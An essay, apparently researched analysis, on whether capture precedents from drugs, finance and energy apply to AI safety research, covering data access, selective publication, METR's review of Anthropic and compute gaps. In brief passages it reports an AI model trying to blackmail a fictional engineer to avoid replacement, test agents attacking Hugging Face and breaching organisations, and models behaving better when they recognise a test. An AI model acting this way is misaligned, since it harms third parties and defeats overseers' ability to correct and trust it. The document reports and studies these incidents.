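# Where pharmaceutical, finance and energy precedents break down for AI safety research

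## What happened in pharmaceuticals, finance and energy, and when does a difference matter?

AI safety research studies whether artificial intelligence systems behave as intended, what harm they can do and how to prevent it. Much of it takes place inside the companies that build the systems, or depends on those companies for money, access or future jobs. Critics fear that the research will end up serving the companies, and they point to the history of other industries. *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius et al., 2026) likens the tactics of AI companies to those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. A policy expert interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell et al., 2024) compared AI with nuclear energy in the 1950s, saying that few credible leaders on AI policy are independent of the industry. Banking has been a common example since the financial crisis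 of 2007–2009. How far these comparisons hold depends on what happened in the older industries and on which differences between AI and those industries would have changed the outcome there.

### The AI terms

The argument is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, and the frontier companies that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the ideas behind these systems first appeared in universities, though industry now dominates frontier work.

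A model of this kind is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a computer gives the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next fragment with the real one, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Later rounds of training reward the model for useful answers or finished tasks. No one specifies the resulting behaviour in advance, so even the developers have to test a trained model to find out what it will do.

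Compute is the processing power used to train and run a model, and training a frontier model usually takes more of it than universities can afford. Anyone who has a model's weights can run the model, alter it and examine its internals. Everyone else can only send it questions, on terms the company sets. If the company publishes the weights for anyone to download, the model is called open-weight.

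### What capture means

The idea of capture comes from the study of regulators. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that industries, as a rule, acquire the regulation they live under and that it is designed and run mainly for their benefit. He listed four favours an industry may seek from the state: cash subsidies, control over the entry of rivals, action on related products (butter producers would like to suppress margarine and encourage bread) and fixed prices. He proposed that any industry with enough political power will try to control entry. His evidence included the Civil Aeronautics Board, then the American airline regulator, which had not let in a new trunk airline since 1938. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, although it has been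 associated with him ever since.

Stigler inferred a regulation's purpose from who gained by it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think this is far too easy, because every regulation moves money around and so always has winners. By their definition, capture occurs when an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Showing that the industry had a motive, or that it gained, is therefore not enough. Anyone who alleges capture should give an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong, evidence that policy moved away from that interest, and evidence that the industry meant to move it and did enough to cause an appreciable part of the shift.

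Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, regulation serves the public less well than it should but better than no regulation would. Stigler worried about rules that shut out competitors, and Carpenter and Moss add corrosive capture, in which firms get rules loosened or left unenforced.

This test concerns the industry's intent. The official may be sincere, having absorbed the industry's views over years of contact. Wei and colleagues drop the requirement of intent and count any case where industry influence produces a policy outcome against the public interest. In this wider sense, capture occurs when experts, evaluators or regulators who should serve the public come to serve an industry's interests, with or without bad faith. The wider sense suits forecasts about AI, since nobody can document the intent behind something that hasn't happened yet. A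 claim that capture has already happened should meet the stricter test.

Academic capture is the capture of researchers through funding, data, jobs or status. Birhane and colleagues class it, along with influence over the media, as a kind of epistemic capture, separate from the capture of regulators. The two are often connected because officials rely on researchers for advice. But academic capture can occur where there is no regulator, which makes it the more pressing worry in a young field.

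The best account of how capture works comes from a finance professor writing about his own profession. In *Preventing Economists' Capture*, Zingales (2014) asks why economists should be immune to the forces they blame for the capture of regulators. Regulators need information that the industry holds, and academics want data from it that their rivals lack, so both have reason to treat the industry kindly. Regulators can earn the most from their skills in the industry they oversee, and many academics are in the same position. Zingales also describes "environmental pressure", in which people overrate the importance of whatever they trained in and hear mostly from others with the same training.

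### Three precedents

In pharmaceuticals, the company that hopes to sell a drug usually pays for the trials that test it. Whoever pays has a say in which patients to enrol, what to compare the drug with, what to measure and when to stop. A sponsor can also lose interest. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Example of Funder Influence on Health Research* (2023), the Duke University cardiologist Adrian Hernandez described a very large trial with roughly neutral results, after which the sponsor had little or no desire to pay for further analyses. David Michaels of George Washington University told the same workshop that a consulting firm working for two drug companies helped delay for ten years the withdrawal of a drug that did more harm than good. The best-known complaint is that industry-funded trials tend to favour the sponsor's product, and it applies to honest trials as well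 as dishonest ones.

The experts who are supposed to judge financial firms include supervisors, economists and expert witnesses. Zingales notes that defendants in financial cases can usually spend more on expert witnesses than plaintiffs can, and that lawyers on both sides want an expert whose published work never contradicts the testimony, so academics who want this work have a reason to stick to one position. Supervisors often depend on the industry for information. When the Roosevelt administration hurriedly drafted its securities laws of 1933 and 1934, the established investment banks supplied much of the information it needed and, according to the account Zingales follows, gained some influence over the legislation in return. After the crash of 2007–2009, commentators on the left and right blamed captured agencies and pointed to staff who moved back and forth between Washington and Wall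 Street. Carpenter and Moss find the charge plausible but far from proven.

Energy offers two precedents, fossil fuels and nuclear power. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) reports that Exxon accurately projected global warming in the late 1970s and chose not to disclose its projections. Fossil-fuel companies went on to fund groups that called the science unsettled, as Michaels told the workshop. They also have close ties to universities, and Birhane and colleagues list seats on academic boards, endowments, student recruitment, advice on courses and leases of university land. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, one critic called the American offshore regulator a rubber stamp for BP. In nuclear power, the influence is subtler. Most people who understand reactors trained to build or run them, and Zingales remarks that a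 nuclear engineer is likely to think that nuclear power can solve the world's problems. He gives the example of France, where graduates of one engineering school fill an unusual share of high office and nuclear plants supply an unusual share of the energy. The example is suggestive at most, because France also had little oil or gas of its own, which could also explain its use of nuclear power.

| | Pharmaceuticals | Finance | Energy |
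|---|---|---|---|
| Who learns of hazards first | The company, during trials; doctors and patients after sale | The firm that holds the risk; outsiders see market prices | Fossil fuels: companies and outside scientists, at about the same time. Nuclear: the plant operator |
| Who can repeat the tests | Another team with money, patients and the drug | Anyone, where data are public; very few, where they are confidential | Fossil fuels: any climate scientist. Nuclear: few people outside operators and public bodies |
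| Who pays for outside research | Drug companies and governments | Universities, with consulting fees and data from firms | Companies and governments |
| Where experts find jobs | Drug companies, hospitals, universities, regulators | Banks, company boards, consultancies, universities, regulators | Oil companies, utilities, universities, regulators |
| What experts want | Publications, grants, treatments that work | Publications, rare data, outside income | Publications and grants; for many nuclear engineers, a future for nuclear power |
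| Whose approval the product needs (United States) | The Food and Drug Administration's, before sale | A regulator's for a new bank; for most products, nobody's verdict on quality | Fossil fuels: permits for wells, none for the fuel's effect on the climate. Nuclear: a licence for each plant |

The three industries have less in common than people who cite them together tend to suggest. They differ in how easily outsiders can do the research themselves. Climate scientists did not need an oil company's permission to measure the atmosphere, so Exxon's silence could delay public knowledge but could not prevent it. Checking a drug trial is harder, because a second trial needs patients, years and a supply of the drug. In finance it depends on the question, since anyone can download share prices but not a bank's internal records.

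Approval requirements vary just as much across the three industries. A new drug must be proven safe and effective before it goes on sale. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives this requirement and the American banking reforms of 2010 as examples of rules whose costs large firms bear more easily than small ones. Oil companies needed no such approval for their products' effects on the climate, but they still funded doubt about climate change.

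This last point also applies outside oil. If influence worked in one of the older industries without a given feature, the lack of that feature in AI doesn't guarantee that AI safety research is safe from influence.

### Which differences count

AI differs from drugs, banking and energy in many ways, most of which have no bearing on capture. A difference between AI and one of these industries counts as a disanalogy here only if it changes a step in how capture worked in that industry.

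Applying this test requires listing the steps, which for a sponsored drug trial are roughly these. The company controls something the researcher needs, such as money or data, and decides whether to provide it taking into account the results it expects. The research as a whole comes to favour the company, and a regulator or doctor then relies on it. Nobody has to lie or even change their mind. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe what philosophers of science call industrial selection, in which companies fund honest researchers whose methods already tend to favour the companies, and then leave those researchers alone. For any proposed difference, we can then ask which of these steps it removes, weakens or strengthens.

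Zingales makes a comparison within economics that passes the test. Macroeconomists work largely from government statistics, while economists who run field experiments often need confidential data from a company. He expects the macroeconomists to be less prone to capture by business. The two groups share journals, training and ambitions, but only the experimenters depend on data that a company can withhold, so the first step of the chain is missing for the macroeconomists.

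AI is newer than the other industries, but that difference alone does not matter, because a company founded last year can pay a professor, hire an inspector or withhold its data as well as one founded in 1900. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) does give reasons why a young and fast-moving industry might be more prone to capture: rapid innovation, the gap between what companies and regulators know, and the concentration of resources in a few hands. Any of these could alter a step. A wide gap in knowledge, for instance, leaves officials more dependent on company experts. But the disanalogy is then the gap itself, which has to be tested separately because an old industry can have one too. Newness also doesn't set AI apart from every precedent, since nuclear power was new in the 1950s, the period that the expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues chose for the comparison.

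Another kind of difference is that a US company can sell a frontier model without first getting a regulator's approval, though *Certified Safe* (2024) argues for seriously considering a regime that would require it. A drug company can sell a drug only after regulators approve it on the basis of research. The company therefore has a strong reason to shape the trials and win over the officials who read them, and those officials can hold the drug back until the evidence arrives. Without such a requirement, AI companies have no reviewer to win over or to demand better evidence from them. They also can't turn the approval process against their rivals, as Stigler expected industries to do, although they may still work to keep rules weak, which is corrosive capture.

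So this difference matters, even before anyone has settled whether it leaves AI more or less open to capture, but only in comparison with some of the precedents. AI lacks the approval step that mattered a great deal for drugs and nuclear plants. It differs very little from oil, because nobody had to approve the fuel's effect on the climate either. Finance falls in between, since a new bank needs permission to open but doesn't need it for most of what it then sells.

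## Does it matter that frontier AI knowledge begins in companies?

Drug makers, banks and oil companies drew on sciences that universities already taught, and gained influence over those sciences by funding some researchers and hiring others. By contrast, most of what anyone knows about a new frontier AI model appears to start as a test result inside the company that trained it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues think technology research differs from most global scientific problems because the industry that might face regulation also produces and controls the data. In the older industries, independent findings could show that a company's account was false. If knowledge of AI begins in the companies, outsiders may never learn that a company's account is missing anything.

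### Companies that knew first

This contrast is partly wrong about the history, because companies in the older industries were also sometimes the first to know about harms. Asbestos firms were among the first to notice that the material damaged lungs, because their own employees fell ill.

Exxon is the best-documented case. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compares the projections that the company's scientists made or reported between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures that followed. Between 63% and 83% of the projections were accurate, depending on the method of comparison. On average, they forecast about 0.2°C of warming per decade and had a skill score of 72%, where 100% means a perfect match with the observed warming. Projections by university and government scientists were no better.

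Exxon's scientists published some of this work in journals. The company deceived the public largely through statements that cast doubt on what its own scientists had found. Outside scientists could reach the same finding without the company's help.

Drug companies have more control, because the sponsor of a trial holds the patient records and nobody else knows the result until the sponsor releases it. Turner and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials*, measured how this affected the medical literature. They took 74 trials of 12 antidepressants that companies had submitted to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator, and looked for each one in the journals. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and all but one of those were published. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a form that made them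 look positive. A doctor who read only the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, when the FDA's figure was 51%.

Turner and colleagues could do this because the regulator had its own file on every trial. Climate scientists had their own thermometers and models. In both cases, people outside the company could find out the truth independently, and that mattered more than who found it first. Nuclear power fits neither side of the original contrast, since much of the knowledge came from government weapons programmes.

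So the comparison should test whether outsiders can learn what frontier companies know without relying on those companies. Bak-Coleman and colleagues fear that in technology they often can't. They liken this to a world where only oil and gas companies had data on how fossil fuels affect the climate, and had convincing legal reasons to keep it private.

### From private results to a misled public

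The simplest way to mislead is to withhold a result. Technology companies are especially likely to have damaging results to withhold, because they routinely measure their users' behaviour and so come across harms without looking for them. Four employees of Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, gave the US Congress internal documents and alleged that the company had hidden research on risks to children who used its apps and virtual-reality headsets. They also said that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers not to gather certain sensitive data. If so, there would be no result to leak later. Meta replied that any deletions would have protected the privacy of minors.

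A company can also publish only what suits it. Meta's researchers have reported that Facebook helps people through grief, improves longevity and gets voters to the polls. Bak-Coleman and colleagues accept that each finding may be true but say that together they give a lopsided picture. In another paper, Facebook employees reported that hate speech fell substantially after the company banned several important accounts at once. The company had acted during a surge of hate speech in 2020, which was likely to subside anyway. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no published Facebook study of an intervention that failed. Outsiders can't tell whether the bans were the company's first attempt or the first with a good result.

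The last method is to design the study to make the welcome answer more likely. When Meta looked for benefits to well-being, it accepted results with up to a 10% probability of arising by chance if there were no real effect. A collaboration between Meta and academics on the 2020 American election used a stricter standard, which corrected for the number of comparisons. People who left the platform voted for Trump 2.6% less. The probability was 1.5% before the correction and 7.6% after it, so the researchers treated the effect as not significant. There are good reasons to make such a correction, but possible harms had to meet a stricter standard than benefits.

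Tests of AI models leave similar room for choice, such as which tasks to set and how many attempts to allow. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed that argument with access to unpublished material and at first found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Its objections included the size and framing of a staff survey and one miscounted answer. In an updated review, METR had no complaint about how Anthropic presented the evidence. None of this suggests bad faith, but someone who read only the risk report would have had trouble finding the miscount.

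### What trial registration relied on

To stop companies from hiding trials, leading medical journals refused from 2005 to publish new ones unless the sponsor had registered them before enrolling the first patient. A 2007 American law required sponsors to register many trials and post their results, usually within a year of completion. Because the list of trials is public, anyone can see which ones never reported results. The register also records the main outcome the researchers plan to measure, so readers can tell if the researchers later substitute a more flattering one.

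Compliance has been patchy. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked 4,209 trials whose results were due under the American rules. Sponsors had reported only 41% on time and 64% at all. Companies did better than universities, perhaps because they had staff whose job was to comply.

Trial registration worked as far as it did because journals controlled publication, which sponsors wanted, and the law backed the journals up. It also helped that sponsors have to recruit patients and get ethical approval, which makes it hard to run ten trials in secret and register only the one that succeeds.

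Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that a technology company can try out study designs in private, or even look at the results, before it publicly commits to a plan. Studies also don't always follow their public plans. One paper from the 2020 election project disclosed three dozen departures, and it later emerged that Meta had introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content during the study period. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to fitting factories with air filters only while someone measures the pollution.

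Copying the medical register would be even harder for frontier AI. Many tests of a model involve no patients or volunteers, and a team can run them quickly and discard them. Journals would also have less power to enforce registration, because frontier companies publish many findings on their own websites. The large training runs that produce new models would be easier to register than individual tests, since there are fewer of them and they cost far more. With a public list of those runs, outsiders would at least know which models exist.

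### What frontier companies publish

Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* credited industry with nearly 90% of the notable AI models of 2024, up from 60% in 2023. That figure covers only who makes models, and people outside a company can still discover things about a model once they can use it. But they have to wait for its release, and unlike the company, they can't see what it does for other users.

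Published research reflects some of this imbalance. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared the output of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. They started with 9,439 papers on generative AI, although their breakdown by group totals only 8,261. With the help of an OpenAI model, they identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 383 from the companies and 795 from the universities.

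The six universities published about twice as many safety papers as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but each company's papers received far more citations than any one university's. The companies increasingly concentrated on testing and on alignment, which means getting a model to behave as its developers intend. Work on ethics and bias now came only from the universities. A keyword search found high-stakes topics, including persuasion, misinformation, medical and financial uses, false answers and copyright, in only 4% of company papers.

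The equivalent figure for the universities was only 6%. If companies avoided these subjects only to protect themselves, academics without the same motive should have studied them much more. Strauss and colleagues' explanation is that companies have commercial reasons to play down risks in products already on sale, and universities lack the usage logs and incident reports they would need to study those risks. A count of publications also can't show whether a company never studied a subject or studied it and kept the results to itself.

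### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives a rare view of information that a company keeps private. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's AI development. If the effect is large, dangerous abilities could arrive sooner than the public or governments expect.

The work ran from 12 August to 29 October. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR at length and reports that the evaluators saw test scores for unreleased models, records of training methods and computing power, and internal surveys. They also held about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic held back a few items it considered too sensitive. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models themselves.

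Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Part of the evidence was an index combining scores from many tests, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval does not include uncertainty about how task difficulty is spread. Brinsa reports that other assumptions about the spread give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well.

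METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. Its rough guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of it, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). In informal polls, employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR gave those answers little weight. A programmer who finishes coding in an hour may still wait days for a training run.

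Outsiders could hardly have reached METR's estimate of the speed-up. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes how the estimate depends partly on three models that Anthropic finished training between July and October and had not released. METR's estimate was higher than the 1.7 Anthropic itself had published because it included newer unreleased models. thezvi argues that the public models alone could support the case for a single jump in ability followed by a return to the old pace. Few people outside the companies have the computing power to train a comparable model and check.

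The assessment also lets readers compare Anthropic's public risk report with the private version. According to Brinsa, the company claimed in the public report of August 2026 that AI had greatly increased research speed, but had not doubled it. The private version gave a central estimate of just under 2 times. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. The public claim therefore matched Anthropic's best guess but omitted how close that guess was to a doubling.

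METR judged that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A drug company wants its trial to succeed, but it's difficult to say whether the understatement served Anthropic's interests. A company about to sell shares might want investors to hear about rapid progress and regulators not to.

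Readers have to take much of METR's assessment on trust, and METR acknowledged that this was not ideal. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose where they depended on redacted material.

Access does not always require this much redaction. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. That report was about the risk of AI agents misbehaving inside the companies, while the later one was about how Anthropic improves its models, which rivals would pay to know.

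### When the harm happens elsewhere

Companies lose some of their head start when a model causes harm outside the company. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days after it ended. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). Hugging Face had gone public before OpenAI knew of its own part, much as doctors sometimes notice a side effect before the manufacturer does. But the fuller account relied on OpenAI's cooperation and came about six weeks after the disclosure, on 26 August, when OpenAI, METR and the research group Redwood published their reports.

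Anthropic's disclosure of similar incidents covered a longer period. On 30 July it announced that its models had breached three organisations during tests going back to April, as the Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). These dates don't show when Anthropic learned of the breaches, so they are not evidence that it delayed disclosing them.

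### Unflattering results and a safety reason for secrecy

Frontier companies publish a good deal that makes their models look bad, which is evidence against expecting them to behave like tobacco firms. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it published a 120-page safety report. Today Headline's *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* describes one of the tests, in which the model often tried to blackmail a fictional engineer to avoid replacement. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report also described the company's own lapses. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists one in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring.

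This openness is evidence against simple suppression, but it is largely voluntary, and other companies have disclosed less or later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model, and Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model. The backlash against Anthropic's blackmail result may have made its competitors less willing to publish.

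A result that makes a company's model look bad can still be weak evidence. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that the researchers behind the blackmail test set out to make the model commit blackmail and tried repeatedly. They argued, reasonably, that extreme examples help people understand the dangers. But a startling result from a fictional office does a company less damage than evidence that its product has harmed actual customers. Several of the subjects that Strauss and colleagues found neglected are ones over which people are already suing AI companies. So the companies may be much less candid about what their models are doing now than about what they might do one day.

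The other difference gives AI companies a reason for secrecy. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in METR's report by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. Drug companies had no comparable argument for hiding failed trials, because disclosing that an antidepressant didn't work doesn't make anyone's depression worse. Nuclear power is the closer precedent, since some knowledge about reactors and their fuel can help people make weapons.

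McCandlish's safety argument is serious, because if a method really does double the speed of AI development, publishing it could spread the danger. But the commercial argument would justify redacting the same passages, and an outsider can't tell which argument decided any particular case. The safety argument also applies much better to methods than to conclusions, and Anthropic did let METR publish the estimate of a doubling. It doesn't obviously explain why the August report left out that a factor of 2 was plausible.

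The safety argument is also a reason to keep information from competitors, but not from everyone. The FDA has long read drug companies' confidential data without passing them to rivals. Thezvi suggests that the US Congress should demand METR's full report, and the argument would not rule that out if officials kept the contents secret.

The concentration of knowledge in frontier AI companies makes it easier to bury findings or publish selectively than in the fossil fuel industry, especially before a model's release, because outsiders have no equivalent of climate scientists' own measurements. Pharmaceutical companies also know first, but AI is worse off because no American regulator routinely holds the complete file and because secrecy now has a respectable defence. AI companies' willingness to publish embarrassing results only partly offsets this, since they still choose which ones to publish.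 Finance is the closest match and differs very little from AI on this point, since outsiders already depend on a bank for its internal records.

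## Can academics check the companies' findings without their models and computing power?

A company that learns something first loses much of its advantage once others can repeat the work. In pharmaceuticals, finance and energy, whether others could repeat it depended on how much they needed from the company.

Anyone with enough money and patients can test a drug that is already on sale. In the 1990s, drug companies introduced a new generation of antipsychotics that cost far more than the old ones. The US National Institute of Mental Health then funded a trial to test whether they were better. Lieberman and colleagues (2005), in *Effectiveness of Antipsychotic Drugs in Patients with Chronic Schizophrenia*, randomly assigned 1,493 patients to one of four newer drugs or to perphenazine, which dates from the 1950s. Within 18 months, 74% had stopped taking their assigned drug. Patients stayed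 on olanzapine longest but also gained the most weight on it. The other three newer drugs did no better than perphenazine. The results came out more than ten years after the first of the four newer drugs went on sale in the United States.

Outsiders can also measure an oil company's pollution without access to its land, by sampling the air downwind. In *Assessment of methane emissions from the U.S. oil and gas supply chain*, Alvarez and colleagues (2018) combined measurements at industry sites with readings from aircraft. They estimated that the U.S. oil and gas industry leaked about 60% more methane in 2015 than the government's inventory showed.

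Banks are harder to check, because often only the bank and its supervisor have the loan files.

### What needing a company's data does to researchers

Zingales thinks that needing private data makes economists kinder to the companies that hold it. He gives the example of a younger colleague who had written favourably about payday loans and was then offered a study with a payday lender. The lender had to approve the study but had no say over its conclusions. If she had published something embarrassing, though, she might never have worked with that lender or any other again.

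Another of his examples involves Enron, the energy company. Louis Wells, a professor at Harvard Business School, had used public sources to write a teaching case about Enron's dispute in India. Enron was unhappy with it, and an administrator asked Wells whether anything could be done. A colleague was using inside information to write a case on the same subject, and Harvard would release that case only with Enron's approval. Wells eventually withdrew his own case and taught a shortened version of the other, which he considered richer. He may well have been right, which makes this kind of influence hard to resist.

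Companies' choices about which studies get their data can bias the evidence even if no researcher softens a finding. In *Uber and the Sherlock Holmes Principle*, Zingales discusses a study by John Barrios and co-authors, who found that traffic deaths rose by 3% when the ride-hailing companies Uber and Lyft entered a city. Without the companies' data, they couldn't tell whether the cause was more traffic or worse driving. Zingales invited both companies to share the data, and a year later neither had replied. Uber did give data to economists studying flexible working hours, who found that flexibility more than doubled what drivers gained from the work. Uber had no right to dispute their conclusions, but it risked little, because the worst likely outcome was a dull paper that nobody would publish. As a result, the evidence about ride-hailing's benefits is better than the evidence about its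 dangers.

Zingales suggests treating a company's silence as a sign that its critics are right. This seems too strong, since a company might also stay silent to protect its customers' privacy or on its lawyers' advice. His other proposal, a public authority that could force companies to share data, would address the underlying problem that companies can withhold it.

AI researchers mostly need access to models, and a company that can refuse access has the same kind of influence over those researchers. How much influence it has depends on what they are trying to find out.

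### What each level of access can answer

| Access | What a researcher can do with it | A safety question it makes answerable |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Send questions and read the answers | Will the product help someone who asks how to make a weapon? |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on chosen examples | Did safety training remove a dangerous ability or only hide it? |
| Weights | Observe and alter the calculations inside the model | Does the model behave well only because it recognises a test? |
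| Training checkpoints and logs | Compare copies of the model saved at different stages of training | Which data or training stage produced a harmful habit? |
| Internal deployment records | See what the model did in real work at the company | How often do the company's own AI agents exceed their instructions? |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) says that auditors of any AI system should at least be able to question it and see its answers, partly because the answers show how the real system behaves. With this kind of access, AI is easier to study than drugs. A researcher can send a model the same question a thousand times in an afternoon, starting afresh each time, which is impossible with a drug and a single patient. The researcher can do this as a customer, without telling the company that it is for research.

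*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes the limits of testing a model only through questions and answers. Testers can't try every possible input, so they can easily miss a failure that only an unusual phrase triggers. They also can't tell whether the model refused a request or a separate filter blocked it. A developer who knows the test questions can correct the answers to those and leave the underlying fault in place. Google told the European Union in 2021, while lobbying over the EU's AI law, that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

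Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a small set of examples. If a few hundred examples are enough to make a model competently answer questions it used to refuse, the model almost certainly had the ability already, because so little training can't teach it much. Companies can sell fine-tuning without handing over the weights, but then they choose which models to offer and which examples to accept.

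A researcher who has a model's weights can calculate which change to a question would push the model towards a forbidden answer, instead of guessing. They can also look for internal patterns that appear when the model recognises a test, suppress them and see whether its behaviour changes. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and reported in the system card (2025) that the model then misbehaved somewhat more often. Academics can't repeat the experiment on the same model unless Anthropic lets them.

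Replication also requires the model to stay the same. A drug's formula doesn't change between trials, but a company can update or withdraw a model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls for outsiders to have lasting access to older versions, and argues that this would also make it harder for developers to report only their best runs.

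Companies have good reason to be careful with deeper access, because someone could steal the weights, and even the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next word can reveal its size and design. One compromise is to let researchers run their own code on the model through an interface that doesn't let them copy it. Casper and colleagues think this would allow almost every test that full access to the weights allows. But the company would still decide who gets access, and even specialist evaluators don't usually get this much. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that most outside evaluations still rely on questions and answers alone.

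### Ten thousand years on four chips

Academics have far less computing power than the companies. Large models train and run on specialised chips called graphics processing units, or GPUs. For *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) asked 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions what they could use for their own projects. The typical researcher could use four GPUs for days at a time, and 85% had no budget for renting computing power. These figures are only a rough guide because the sample was small and mostly made up of PhD students who had heard about the survey online or from colleagues.

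The largest training run with a published estimate produced Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, estimates that it took about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, though it marks this figure as speculative. Suppose that each of the academic's GPUs performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so that four of them perform 1.6 × 10¹⁵. The run would then take

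5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 3.1 × 10¹¹ seconds,

which is about 10,000 years. Even this is generous, because the A100, a common chip in the survey, can't exceed about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at full speed.

Frontier companies have far more computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, a more powerful chip than the A100, at the end of 2025. At the assumed speed, those chips together could have finished the same run in a little over a week. OpenAI used about half of its computing power that year to serve customers. Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models how safety research has to compete for the rest with work on more capable models. Renting enough chips would be too expensive for a university, since Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost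 about $490 million.

Most safety research, however, studies existing models, and using a model takes far less computing power than training one. As a rule of thumb, a model performs about two operations per weight for each fragment of text. Suppose a researcher gives 10,000 questions to a model with 30 billion weights, and each question and answer together come to 1,000 fragments. The test takes about 6 × 10¹⁷ operations, roughly a billionth of Grok 4's training run. Four GPUs could finish it in about an hour, even at a tenth of the speed assumed above.

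Between 70% and 80% of academics in the survey reported using their chips for work such as fine-tuning, running finished models and training small ones, and 57% analysed models. They can also train more than they tend to assume. Pythia-1B, a research model with a billion weights, originally took three days to train on 64 GPUs. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated from short test runs that four A100s could train it in 18 days with better settings. A version with 6.9 billion weights would take the same four chips 170 days, longer than almost any respondent could book them.

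Computing power becomes the obstacle when the question is about training itself. OpenAI's image model CLIP was a great success in 2021, and researchers at first credited one feature of how it learned. Khandelwal and colleagues point out that this explanation lasted for years, until controlled experiments showed that it gave the feature too much credit. Those experiments required training comparable models from scratch, and researchers at Google DeepMind ran them. Anyone who wanted to test a claim that a new training method makes frontier models safer would face the same problem. A small model might respond to the method differently, and only another frontier company would have the computing power to test it on a frontier model.

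### What open-weight models can stand in for

Academics can avoid much of this problem by downloading a model that is nearly as good. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (May 2026), Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and found the last date on which no model was clearly better, based on a combined score from many tests. On average, that date was four months earlier.

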